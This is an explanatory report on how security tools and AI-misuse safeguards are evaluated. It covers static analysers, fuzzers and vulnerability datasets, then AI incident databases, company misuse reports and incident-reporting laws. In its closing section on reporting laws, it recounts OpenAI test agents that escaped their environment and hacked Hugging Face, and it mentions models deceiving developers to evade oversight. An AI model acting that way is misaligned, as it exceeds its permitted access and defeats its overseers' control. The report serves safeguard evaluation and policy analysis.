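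Together the seven tools found 48 of the 165 flaws, or 29%. Only a quarter of the attacks in the smart-contract study were in scope, but here 162 of the flaws (98%) were, meaning that at least one tool had a rule for them. The tools found 30% of those. Li and colleagues judged that 24 of the missed flaws are hard for any static analyser to find, for example because they depend on how much memory a program will use. For the other 90 in-scope misses, the tools' rules were too crude to recognise the real flaw. Changing the weights of the test suite to match real flaws would have done little about these misses.

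The catalogue of real flaws is also uneven, with a single library, jackson-databind, supplying 38 of the 165 flaws. All 38 were of one kind, and the tools missed every one. Without that library, the combined detection rate would be 38% instead of 29%. Anyone building a catalogue of incidents also has to decide whether to count similar cases separately or as one.

### How the definition of a hit changes the result

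In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) tested five free analysers and one commercial one on 192 CVE flaws in 27 C programs. A flaw often affects several functions (the C equivalent of methods), so they counted hits in four ways.

| What counts as a hit | Best single tool | Best combination of tools |
|---|---|---|
| A warning of any kind on at least one affected function | 53% | 70% |
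| A warning of the right kind on at least one affected function | 30% | 43% |
| A warning of any kind on every affected function | 36% | 57% |
| A warning of the right kind on every affected function | 20% | 31% |

The same tool found 53% or 20% of the same flaws, depending on the definition. The combinations look better, but they also flagged about 15 percentage points more of the functions. Only 223 of the 55,203 functions (0.4%) contained a known flaw, so nearly all of the roughly 8,000 extra flags were on functions with no known flaw.

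Lipp and colleagues cite other studies for results on artificial suites instead of running the tools on one themselves. Some analysers in those studies found around 80% of planted flaws, and in one study Infer, which Lipp and colleagues also tested, found 79% across four kinds of flaw. The 80% and 20–53% figures therefore come from different experiments, so the contrast between them is weaker evidence than the Java study. One of the six tools, CodeQL, had also produced no results on one group of programs after more than two weeks, and the team counted all 59 flaws in that group as misses. That is the right way to measure what a user would get, but it may understate how well CodeQL's underlying technique works.

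The Java results depend just as much on what counts as a detection. Semgrep gave some warning in the right file for 60 of the 165 flaws, more than any other tool. When Li and colleagues counted only warnings that identified the right method and the right kind of flaw, Semgrep detected nine flaws and Horusec detected 21.

*To What Extent Could We Detect Field Defects?* (Thung et al., 2012) tested bug-finding tools on ordinary programming errors that users had reported in three Java programs. It counted an error as found if a tool had flagged at least one of the faulty lines. By that measure, the tools found 50% to 95% of the errors, depending on the program and the tools used. *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (Habib and Pradel, 2018) points out that nobody had checked whether the warnings described the errors, and that one tool flagged up to 57% of all lines, enough to hit many errors by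 chance.

Habib and Pradel ran three popular tools on 594 real errors from 15 Java projects. The tools produced 5,247 warnings. The researchers kept 153 candidates that fell on lines the developers later changed or that disappeared after the fix, then read each one to see whether it described the error. The tools had found 27 of the 594 errors, or 4.5%. The two studies used different programs and tools, so the definition of a hit explains only part of the difference, though probably much of it.

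Of 20 missed errors that Habib and Pradel examined, 14 were unrelated to any pattern the tools check for. They were mistakes in the program's logic, such as a forgotten special case, which a tool can't detect without information about what the program should do. Missing checks and faulty logic were also among the leading causes of theft from smart contracts.

### Simple code and planted patterns

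Artificial cases can be easier to detect than real ones of the same kind, and path traversal is the clearest example. In a path traversal attack, someone supplies a file name that makes the program open private files outside its permitted folder. CodeQL and SpotBugs found all of the OWASP Benchmark's path traversal cases but only 16.7% of the real ones.

A typical benchmark case reads a file name from the user and opens that file a few lines later. In CVE-2018-9159, one method receives the name, partly cleans it and stores it in an object, and a different method later retrieves it and opens the file. To find this flaw, a tool has to follow the name from one method to the other and recognise that the cleaning was incomplete. The benchmark case requires neither step. *Evaluating Bug Finders* (Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, 2015), a paper by researchers at the US standards agency NIST, similarly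 calls code complexity a major hindrance for static analysers.

The same thing happens with tools for Android apps. *A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android* (2024) reports that three tools found 100% of the flaws in a suite of deliberately vulnerable apps, counting only the kinds of flaw that each tool supports. The researchers conclude that most tools can handle simple patterns.

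Artificial flaws can also be unrealistic in ways that make them harder. Researchers often test fuzzers, which search for inputs that crash a program, on programs with bugs inserted by other software. In *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2020) compared what an input must do to trigger 2,669 artificial bugs from three benchmarks with what it must do to trigger 80 real CVE flaws.

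Programs often compare part of the input with a fixed value before continuing. An image viewer, for example, may check that a file starts with the right characters. In LAVA-M, a widely used benchmark with automatically inserted bugs, 92% of these comparisons involved a 32-bit whole number, compared with 17% in real programs. Real programs more often compared single characters, which a fuzzer can guess far more easily. LAVA-M was too easy in other respects. Its programs never altered the input before the comparison, whereas real programs did so in about 62% of cases. A LAVA-M bug also crashes the program as soon as the input contains the right number, while a real flaw often also requires the program to be in a particular state.

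Geng and colleagues then changed the inserted bugs in one LAVA-M program and ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, five times for five hours on each version. With a realistic mix of comparisons, AFL found the bugs much more easily. When the program altered the input first, AFL found none. With both changes, the closest match to real software, AFL found significantly more bugs than in the original, so the unrealistic benchmark had understated AFL's performance.

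Such errors can reverse a ranking. Geng and colleagues describe a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which a newer fuzzer, Angora, found almost all of the LAVA bugs and AFL did worse. But on some real programs, AFL found more flaws than Angora. Angora is good at working out which input will satisfy a comparison, which is nearly the only obstacle in LAVA-M.

Some artificial benchmarks are more realistic. The third one that Geng and colleagues studied consists of small programs with flaws that security experts wrote by hand. Its comparisons resembled those in real software, and 40% of its cases altered the input first. Its mix of flaws was still unrealistic, since buffer overflows (writing more data than the reserved space can hold) made up about 12% of its bugs but 76% of the CVE list's entries for the five most common types of memory flaw. For some of their test cases, Lipp and colleagues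 put real past flaws back into current versions of the same programs. They saw no difference in how well the tools did on these and on flaws in their original setting. This is modest evidence that a real case can remain valid when moved into a new test, because the two groups involved different programs.

Fuzzing researchers also score fuzzers by how much of a program's code they run, which can be measured without any bugs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours each to test whether this proxy predicts how many bugs a fuzzer finds. The two were very strongly correlated, but ranking the fuzzers by code run did not agree strongly with ranking them by bugs found. A score can therefore correlate well with the real outcome and still rank close competitors in the wrong order.

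### Tools tuned to the test

Developers can also raise a score by tuning their tool to a public test. Contrast's results are what such tuning would produce. It had 46 rules, the fewest of the seven Java tools, and did best on a suite that covers 11 kinds of weakness, but it found almost nothing in real programs with 37 kinds. Li and colleagues offer no evidence that its developers tuned it to the benchmark, and a small tool built for common web flaws might score the same way without tuning.

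The way researchers choose tools can also make a test suite look more predictive than it is. The Java study included only tools that detected at least two kinds of flaw in an artificial benchmark such as OWASP's. This requirement was low enough that Horusec and Insider both met it despite scoring poorly on the suite, but it would have excluded a tool that detected fewer kinds of artificial flaw, however well it detected real ones.

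### Wrong labels, leaked answers and rare flaws

Developers also train and test machine-learning detectors on collections of the same type, so a detector can get a high score by learning the quirks of the collection.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, examined the most popular collections and found three kinds of error.

First, many labels are wrong. To build a large collection with little effort, researchers label every function changed in a security fix as flawed. Developers often tidy up neighbouring code in the same change, so many of those functions were harmless. Ding and colleagues had three people review 50 supposedly flawed functions from each of several collections, and took the figures for others from an earlier study. In BigVul, which many researchers use, only 25% of the labels were correct.

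The second is duplication, which means a model can answer some test items from memory. In BigVul, 12.7% of the flawed functions in the test portion were exact copies of functions in the training portion. In CVEFixes, another collection, the share was 18.9%.

The third error, which Ding and colleagues call time travel, comes from splitting a collection into training and test sets at random. A model may then be trained on the repaired version of a function and tested on the older, flawed version, an advantage it never has in real use.

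Ding and colleagues built a cleaner collection, PrimeVul, with 6,968 flawed and 228,800 harmless functions. They removed duplicates and labelled a function as flawed only if the CVE description identified it or it was the only function that the fix changed. About 90% of these labels were correct. They used the oldest 80% of the code changes for training and the newest 10% for testing, so the test changes were newer than any used in their own training.

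The table shows results for StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter language model for code. The last column gives the share of flawed functions it caught when Ding and colleagues set it to flag at most 0.5% of harmless ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Flaws caught at a false positive rate of 0.5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3% | 30.9% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
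| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% | 10.4% |

StarCoder2's accuracy, the share of all functions it classified correctly, rose slightly as the model became nearly useless. Flawed functions make up under 3% of the PrimeVul test, so a program that labeled every function safe would be 97.3% accurate, making it more accurate than StarCoder2.

The fall in F1 from 68% to 3% is the result people usually quote, but it mixes several effects. F1 drops automatically when flaws become rarer, because the same false positive rate then produces more wrong warnings for each correct one. The last column avoids this problem, since detection and false positive rates don't depend on how common flaws are. In that column, the model falls from 31% to 10% when it is trained and tested on PrimeVul, so it loses about two-thirds of its apparent ability even after accounting for flaws being rarer. The further drop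 to 3% comes from training on BigVul and then testing on different data.

The proportion of flawed code still matters to a user because it affects how many warnings are false. With PrimeVul's mix of flawed and unflawed code, a tool that caught 10.4% of the flaws at a false positive rate of 0.5% would give about 72 correct warnings and 126 false ones. If the programs that Lipp and colleagues studied are typical, real code has an even lower share of known flaws, so at the same rates false warnings would outnumber correct ones by much more.

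The ranking also changed. StarCoder2 had the highest F1 of five models on BigVul, but the lowest on PrimeVul after being trained on PrimeVul. The five scores were within six points of each other on each test, so small differences determined both rankings.

Ding and colleagues also gave models pairs of nearly identical functions, one flawed and one repaired. StarCoder2 classified both functions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and classified both as safe in 88.3%. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing, even when told to reason step by step. These models are now old, and the agents that found most of the flaws behind recent smart-contract thefts are far more capable. The evidence about the tests still applies, because a faulty collection can inflate a new model's score in the same ways.

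*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) suggests what the models had been learning. It found that a detector can score highly when given only the number of times each word occurs in a function, without their order. Word counts alone can't reveal a security flaw, so the detector must be relying on features that happen to go with the label. It also found that nine in ten papers from the preceding five years asked a model to judge a single function in isolation. In almost all cases, the function alone doesn't contain enough information, because whether it is dangerous depends on what the rest of the program passes to it.

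Even a tool that uses no machine learning can have access to the answers. Horusec, the Java tool that found the most real flaws, includes a separate program that looks up a project's software libraries in a list of published vulnerabilities. This program identified another 49 of the 165 flaws, which would have raised Horusec's result from 13% to 42%. Li and colleagues left these out because the program is not a static analyser. They should also be left out of any estimate of prevention, because a lookup works only after somebody else has found and published the flaw.

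### Why developers still use small artificial tests

These problems have been known for years, but testing has changed little. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, 2026) reviewed 246 static security analysers from papers published up to the end of 2024, along with 347 evaluations of them. They found that researchers mostly wrote their own benchmarks, which were too small for a robust assessment. The flaws the analysers found were rarely exploitable, and many papers did not report a tool's limitations.

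The labor required is part of the reason. Li and colleagues started with 680 Java programs that had a CVE flaw and a known fix, and could turn only 165 of them into working test cases. This took 13.5 person-months, and checking the locations of the flaws took another three.

Some records of real flaws don't have enough detail to use. Ranganath and Mitra (2019), in *Are Free Android App Security Analysis Tools Effective in Detecting Known Vulnerabilities?*, tested 14 tools on 42 small apps, each built to contain one known flaw. Together, the tools found 30 of the 42. To check whether these flaws resembled those in real apps, the researchers turned to the CVE list. Most reports didn't explain how the flaw arose or whether anyone could exploit it, and app stores usually offered only the latest version of an app, in which the developer might have fixed the flaw. The researchers instead counted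 how often 111,000 real apps used the same Android functions as their test apps. They describe this as a weak measure, since an app can use a function safely.

### Security products in the field

Even a test on real flaws doesn't show what happens when people use a tool. Wimmer, Schwalb and colleagues applied two Java tools at two companies and found that the tools could have detected none of the defects that had reached customers. The researchers also estimated that a tool would pay for itself by catching only three or four such defects, so a tool with very low coverage may still be worth using.

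Antivirus software has been tested in something closer to a clinical trial. *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, 2013) followed 50 people for four months as they used monitored laptops in daily life, all with the same regularly updated antivirus product. Malware reached 38% of the laptops and infected 20%. These figures can't be compared directly with laboratory results, which usually report the share of malware samples a product detects rather than the share of users infected. A product might detect 99% of samples and still leave many users infected if they encounter enough malware. To count the infections the product missed, the researchers had to examine the laptops themselves, because a product's own logs contain only what it detected.

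Large organisations use a different type of product, endpoint detection and response, which watches computers for signs of an intrusion. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the best-known public tests, which reproduce the methods of real hacking groups. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed the four rounds of tests from 2018 to 2022. In each round, MITRE chose one or two groups and carried out their typical attacks on computers with the vendors' products installed. It recorded whether each product detected each step, and in the later rounds it also tested whether products blocked the attack.

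The results show whether a product can notice and stop particular attacks that real groups have used, which an artificial suite cannot show. But vendors can summarise the results in very different ways. CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection across the 20 steps of the 2020 round, and other vendors made similar claims. Those 20 steps contained 174 smaller ones. Shen and colleagues found that CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of these and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm. It therefore noticed 87% of the smaller steps and raised an alarm on 37%.

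MITRE also marks alerts that appeared only after someone changed the product's settings for the test, but it counts them in full in its summary measures. Such changes are direct evidence of fitting a product to a test. A customer who uses the ordinary settings may not get those alerts.

The context in which a step appears also affects the results. In the 2022 round, 21 of 22 products blocked each of the first two attacks, which ran as connected sequences. Four later tests took steps from a longer attack in the detection trial and ran them alone, and 16, 12, 15 and 20 of the 22 products blocked them. Copying all the data from a disk may be routine maintenance or theft, and a product often needs data on the preceding activity to tell the difference. Tests that split an attack into separate pieces can therefore underestimate protection against the whole attack, though they may be more realistic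 for intruders who avoid the conspicuous early steps.

MITRE's results can't provide incident coverage, because one or two groups per round are not a representative sample of intrusions, and the measures weight every step equally, whether or not stopping it would have prevented the harm. None of the summary measures in these rounds counted false alarms. Progress from one round to the next is also hard to measure. AhnLab's product detected 52% of steps in 2020 and 76% in 2022, but the attacks had changed.

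### EPSS and the prediction of real attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the clearest case of a security score that people routinely check against what attackers later do. It scores software flaws rather than security tools, giving each CVE (a publicly catalogued flaw) a probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. Organisations have far more known flaws than they can fix at once. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes new scores every day.

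FIRST judges the scores with two measures. Suppose an organisation decides to fix every flaw above a certain score first.

coverage = exploited flaws that it prioritised ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws that it prioritised ÷ all flaws that it prioritised

Coverage here resembles incident coverage, except that it counts each flaw once, regardless of how many attacks use it or how much damage they do. Efficiency is the share of the work that went into flaws attackers were using. Neither measure is very informative alone, because fixing every flaw would give perfect coverage but very low efficiency.

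Before EPSS, many organisations prioritised flaws by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates them from 0 to 10. FIRST compared EPSS and CVSS on 139,473 flaws. Attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of these in October 2023.

| Rule | Flaws prioritised | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82.2% | 4.0% |
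| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The EPSS rule caught fewer of the exploited flaws but required less than a twentieth of the work. CVSS measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is, so its low efficiency doesn't make it a bad measure of severity. But it shows that a careful expert rating can be a poor forecast of which flaws attackers will choose. A related concern is that the tools in the Java study found three of the five low-severity flaws but only about a third of the 40 most severe.

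EPSS depends on records that took the security industry decades to build. CVE identifiers let its developers match a flaw's description in one database with attack code in another and a sighting of an attack in a third. Security companies continually supply new sightings from decoy computers and sensors on their customers' networks, so FIRST can check each forecast against attacks seen later. Public lists of exploited flaws, such as the one the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published since 2021, also help. AI misuse has no equivalent of the CVE list to connect such records.

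EPSS uses data only on attacks that somebody's sensors detect. A flaw that an intruder uses quietly against a few targets may count as unexploited, and one without a CVE identifier gets no score. The recorded attacks are also only attempts, many of which fail. FIRST can therefore measure how well EPSS predicts observed exploitation attempts, but not how much damage a given policy would have prevented.

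## What the records of AI misuse contain

To calculate a safeguard's incident coverage, researchers need a catalogue of misuse incidents with enough detail to judge whether the safeguard would have stopped each one. Public records of AI misuse come mainly from incident databases and AI companies' misuse reports. The databases rely largely on news coverage, so they describe harm that somebody noticed but rarely include the requests that the attacker sent to a model. AI companies can see those requests, and their reports summarise what banned users did, but the companies often know little about the harm that followed.

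### Incident databases

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, hoping that AI developers would learn from failures as airlines learn from crashes. His *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) describes it broadly, as a repository of real-world harms associated with AI. His examples include a camera system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager toward suicide, and criminals who used face-swapping software to pass a financial company's identity checks. Only the last is misuse, so anyone using the database to score safeguards against misuse must first separate such cases from the accidents.

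The database's editors are still revising their criteria after eight years, so a recorded rise in one kind of incident may partly reflect a change in those criteria. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI incident, which makes totals from different databases hard to compare.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage. Smaller collections include the AIAAIC Repository and the Political Deepfakes Database. Researchers on the ROGUE-AI project built a separate catalogue of incidents involving AI agents.

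The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk, cause and severity. It collects no incidents of its own, so adding its entries to the database's would count the same incidents twice. If the classifications are accurate, they could help researchers find misuse incidents and estimate the mix of incidents.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small check of that accuracy. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using only the database's reports, and then settled on one answer for each classification. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and the team compared their answers with the reviewers' agreed answers.

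The two reviewers rated every incident's severity for ten types of harm and often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. MIT suggests that incomplete incident reports were one reason for the disagreement. Such disagreement is a problem for calculating coverage by loss, because someone has to judge the severity of any incident that has no dollar figure, and two careful analysts could weight the same catalogue quite differently.

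Several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, broad type of risk and causes. The classification of causes includes whether the harm was intentional, which helps separate misuse from accidents. The models did much worse at assigning the risk levels defined in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers' answers less often than expected by chance. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on every classification.

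The team developed and tested those clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks. The pilot is weak evidence about how well models classify misuse because only two of the ten incidents came from the category for malicious actors, even though it is one of the three most common in the database.

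### Misuse reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Many entries describe the attacker's targets and methods at length and list the websites and accounts involved. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

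Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations, and wrote a summary of each. This set is closer to a proper catalogue than to a collection of striking cases, but it covers only hacking by people whom Anthropic caught.

OpenAI now publishes shorter reports on one or two operations at a time. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted a fake think tank, and it separates what the operators did with AI from what they did without it. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated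 in China. The last broader collection among these reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), lists eight case studies, four of which are covert influence operations.

Propaganda is the most common misuse in these reports, but it may not be the main way people misuse ChatGPT. The mix of reported incidents also depends on what OpenAI's investigators look for and what the company chooses to publish.

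Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which comes out about once a quarter, covers misuse of Google's own Gemini models and of other companies' tools in its latest edition, dated November 16. Google can report on other companies' tools partly because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffered them and can therefore uncover misuse of any model. A company that looks only at its own accounts would miss misuse of other companies' models. According to CyberInsider, the third-quarter edition drew on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of known attackers and activity detected on Google's platforms. In one case, a criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large operation to steal login details in under six hours.

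### Three published cases

Three cases from Anthropic's September report show how much detail is public. The first column below covers a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The second covers a technology company in Istanbul that sold a platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The third covers one person in rural Bangladesh who automated production of fake news favouring the Awami League, a party then out of power.

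| | European hacktivist | Malaysian election platform | Bangladeshi fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Stolen access keys, number not given | 1 | 29 |
| Prompts | Not published | Not published | Not published, but the output format is described |
| Refusals | None mentioned | Several full or partial refusals, number not given | None mentioned |
| Other tools | Custom software, a public framework for hacking agents, unnamed AI models | About 1,000 fake accounts on X, a fake news site | Scripts for producing and uploading videos, probably another company's image model |
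| Detection | Not explained | Anthropic's internal detection | Anthropic's internal investigations |
| Known harm | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, 12–26 gigabytes of data taken | Fake accounts active, no evidence of reaching real communities | Videos on three social media platforms, no evidence of a wider audience |

Outsiders cannot replay any of these cases as they can replay a theft from a smart contract. They would need the attacker's requests in order, any attached files, the version of Claude, and the safeguards running at the time. Anthropic does not publish the full requests, which could give other attackers a working example. It also does not name the version of Claude used in each of the three cases. Researchers could write new requests from the summaries, but a safeguard may respond differently to those than to the originals.

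The refusals in the Malaysian case show why it can be hard to decide whether a safeguard "caught" an incident. Claude refused to help with one fabricated dossier because it identified the dossier as material for political defamation. A benchmark would count that refusal as a success, yet the operator kept working and built a platform that covered all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies. Benchmarks usually score single requests, but a misuse incident may consist of hundreds, most of which look harmless.

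A refusal can also prevent the worst part of an operation without stopping the rest. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic produced propaganda for a local radio station. The user wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them, and Claude refused. The broadcasts continued, but recording the case only as a miss would leave out that refusal, which may have been the most important thing the safeguards did.

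In the Bangladeshi case, the amount of misuse recorded depends on whether one counts operations, accounts or runs of the operator's program. One operation used 29 accounts. Each run requested 15 headlines and three full stories, and Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 runs. A safeguard that closed 28 of the accounts would have stopped 97% of them, but the operation could have continued on the last one.

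The evidence of harm is strongest in the hacktivist's case. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which revealed people's political opinions. It also included student applications with data on minors. The hacktivist also built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. But Anthropic does not estimate the financial cost or say what happened to the people exposed.

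Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories run from content confined to one community on one platform to much wider exposure. It places the Malaysian operation in Category Two, the Bangladeshi one in Category Three and the Central African one, which went out daily on FM radio, in Category Four. The scale measures how far content spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind or vote. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation is live and then has to rely on outside evidence. For example, the Malaysian operator's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

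More data on harm exists when investigators at other organizations have studied the same operation. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude and stole data through hotel Wi-Fi networks, and it cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method. Someone had to connect the two accounts by hand because the companies' records share no identifier.

### Misuse that the records leave out

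Company reports contain only misuse that somebody eventually caught. If the most careful attackers are the least likely to be caught, a safeguard will look better against the published cases than it would against all misuse. The smart-contract catalogue had the opposite bias, because it left out thefts that the tools had already prevented.

Outside tips reduce this bias a little. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. Anthropic learned of the Central African operation through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Such cases are especially useful for scoring safeguards because the company's own systems did not find them first.

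Anthropic says it used what it learned from each misuse operation it reported to strengthen its safeguards, and it built automated detections for the behaviour in several of them. Later versions of those safeguards should do well on the same cases, so a fair test would need to use only cases from after the safeguards were last updated.

Companies publish only some of the cases they catch, which further distorts the record. Anthropic banned millions of accounts in the first half of 2026, many of them perhaps for reasons unrelated to serious harm, but its September report describes only a small number of operations. Such a report is more likely to include an elaborate state-backed campaign than a routine scam, even if routine scams cause more harm in total.

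News-based catalogues contain the incidents that drew attention. A fake video of a president is likely to make the news, while a small fraud may not, particularly if the victim is embarrassed or never learns that AI was involved. Reporters may also not be able to tell which model an attacker used, and sometimes the attacker doesn't know either. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model.

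Catalogues and company reports also differ in how many failed operations they include. Anthropic found that most of the influence content it uncovered drew little or no genuine response, and OpenAI says the campaign in its August report seems to have reached relatively small audiences. Journalists have little reason to cover propaganda that few people read. Combining the two sources would mix successful attacks with attempts that may have caused no harm and arguably are not incidents.

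Providers have no logs of the misuse of open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and run them on a private computer, where no company sees the requests or can close an account. Such misuse enters the records only if someone finds evidence on the victim's side. This gap can also make a provider's safeguards seem more effective than they are. If stricter filters lead attackers to switch from a commercial model to an open-weight one, the provider will record less misuse even if the total harm stays the same.

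Even for commercial models, one provider's log may cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for another company's video model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts.

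How much of an operation a safeguard could have prevented depends partly on what the operators did without AI. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators in OpenAI's October report ran a fake research centre in Latin America. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, among other things, but much of what the centre published was apparently original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for a Russian operation. A perfect safeguard on ChatGPT might have stopped the fake documents but left the research centre running.

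No public record gives the total number of misuse attempts or the number that safeguards stopped, which is the biggest gap in the records. Suppose a company reports 40 operations that got past its safeguards. Its list would be the same whether the safeguards had stopped another 360 operations (90% of attempts) or only another 40 (50%).

Counts of banned accounts cannot fill this gap, partly because a banned user may return with a new account. Anthropic expects the operator in Bangladesh to try this. Refusal counts have a similar problem, because one determined attacker can produce hundreds of refusals.

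### Why companies and governments share so little

McGregor hoped companies and governments would contribute their incident data to a shared network of databases. Eight years later, they have not done so on the scale he wanted, and he thinks legal liability is a large part of the reason.

Companies are in the best position to explain why an AI system failed, but recording the harm their products cause may create evidence against them. People suing for damages have to show harm, and they can demand a company's internal documents through a process called discovery. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome. Companies still keep user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which can serve some of the same purposes without being called records of harm.

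Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do publish misuse reports, but these describe harm that an outsider tried to cause and the company helped to stop, so they carry less legal risk than an account of a product that hurt its own users. If McGregor is right, companies are least likely to publish misuse cases in which they ignored warnings or their safeguards failed badly. Anyone scoring safeguards would particularly want to include those cases.

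Some lawyers see more benefit in liability. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo argues that negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, another law professor, says that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without examining an AI system's inner workings. If so, keeping poor records protects a company less than it might expect. Calo and McGregor could both be right, since the threat of lawsuits could lead companies to test more and publish less.

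Governments collect data on plane crashes and the side effects of medicines, but they have no similar tradition of tracking harm from software. McGregor argues that politics is the main obstacle. Sharing information about a security flaw helps software companies as well as the public, whereas a government list of harms could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which publishes data on dangerous products, had to fight for that power, which remains contested.

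He therefore recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and expand later. That would suit research on safeguards fairly well, because hacking with AI would probably be among the first kinds of misuse covered, although scams and propaganda might be added only later. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could improve safeguards, but outside researchers would get no new data for testing them.

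### Reporting laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the law lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition.

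Most of the misuse described above would fall below these thresholds. Anthropic reports no injuries in the hacktivist, Malaysian or Bangladeshi cases, and no damage approaching $1 billion, so SB 53 probably would not have required a report on any of them. Arnold and Llerena say that a mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary. That is less detail than Anthropic publishes voluntarily.

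A serious accident may also fall outside the law's reporting requirements. In July 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so it was not misuse. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the event, partly because it is unclear whether the agents deceived their developer or demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

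The EU's AI Act also limits mandatory reports to serious incidents. The duty applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and to providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software used in hiring. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI governance software, reported in June that lawmakers had agreed to delay key obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Companies send their incident reports to the authorities, not to a public database, so regulators may learn much more about misuse from the Act than independent researchers do.

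The United States has no comparable federal law. A bill before Congress, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026), would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to create a voluntary reporting programme for AI flaws. According to a summary by the House Science Committee Republicans, the bill also supports common definitions and a national database. McGregor notes that it would define misuse, alongside terms such as vulnerability and accident. Shared definitions would make it easier to combine records from different companies, but a voluntary database would contain only what companies chose to report.

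A second bill, H.R. 9477, would require AI companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, and would require the department to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The listed incidents include models that try to evade human oversight, which is a different problem from people misusing a model.

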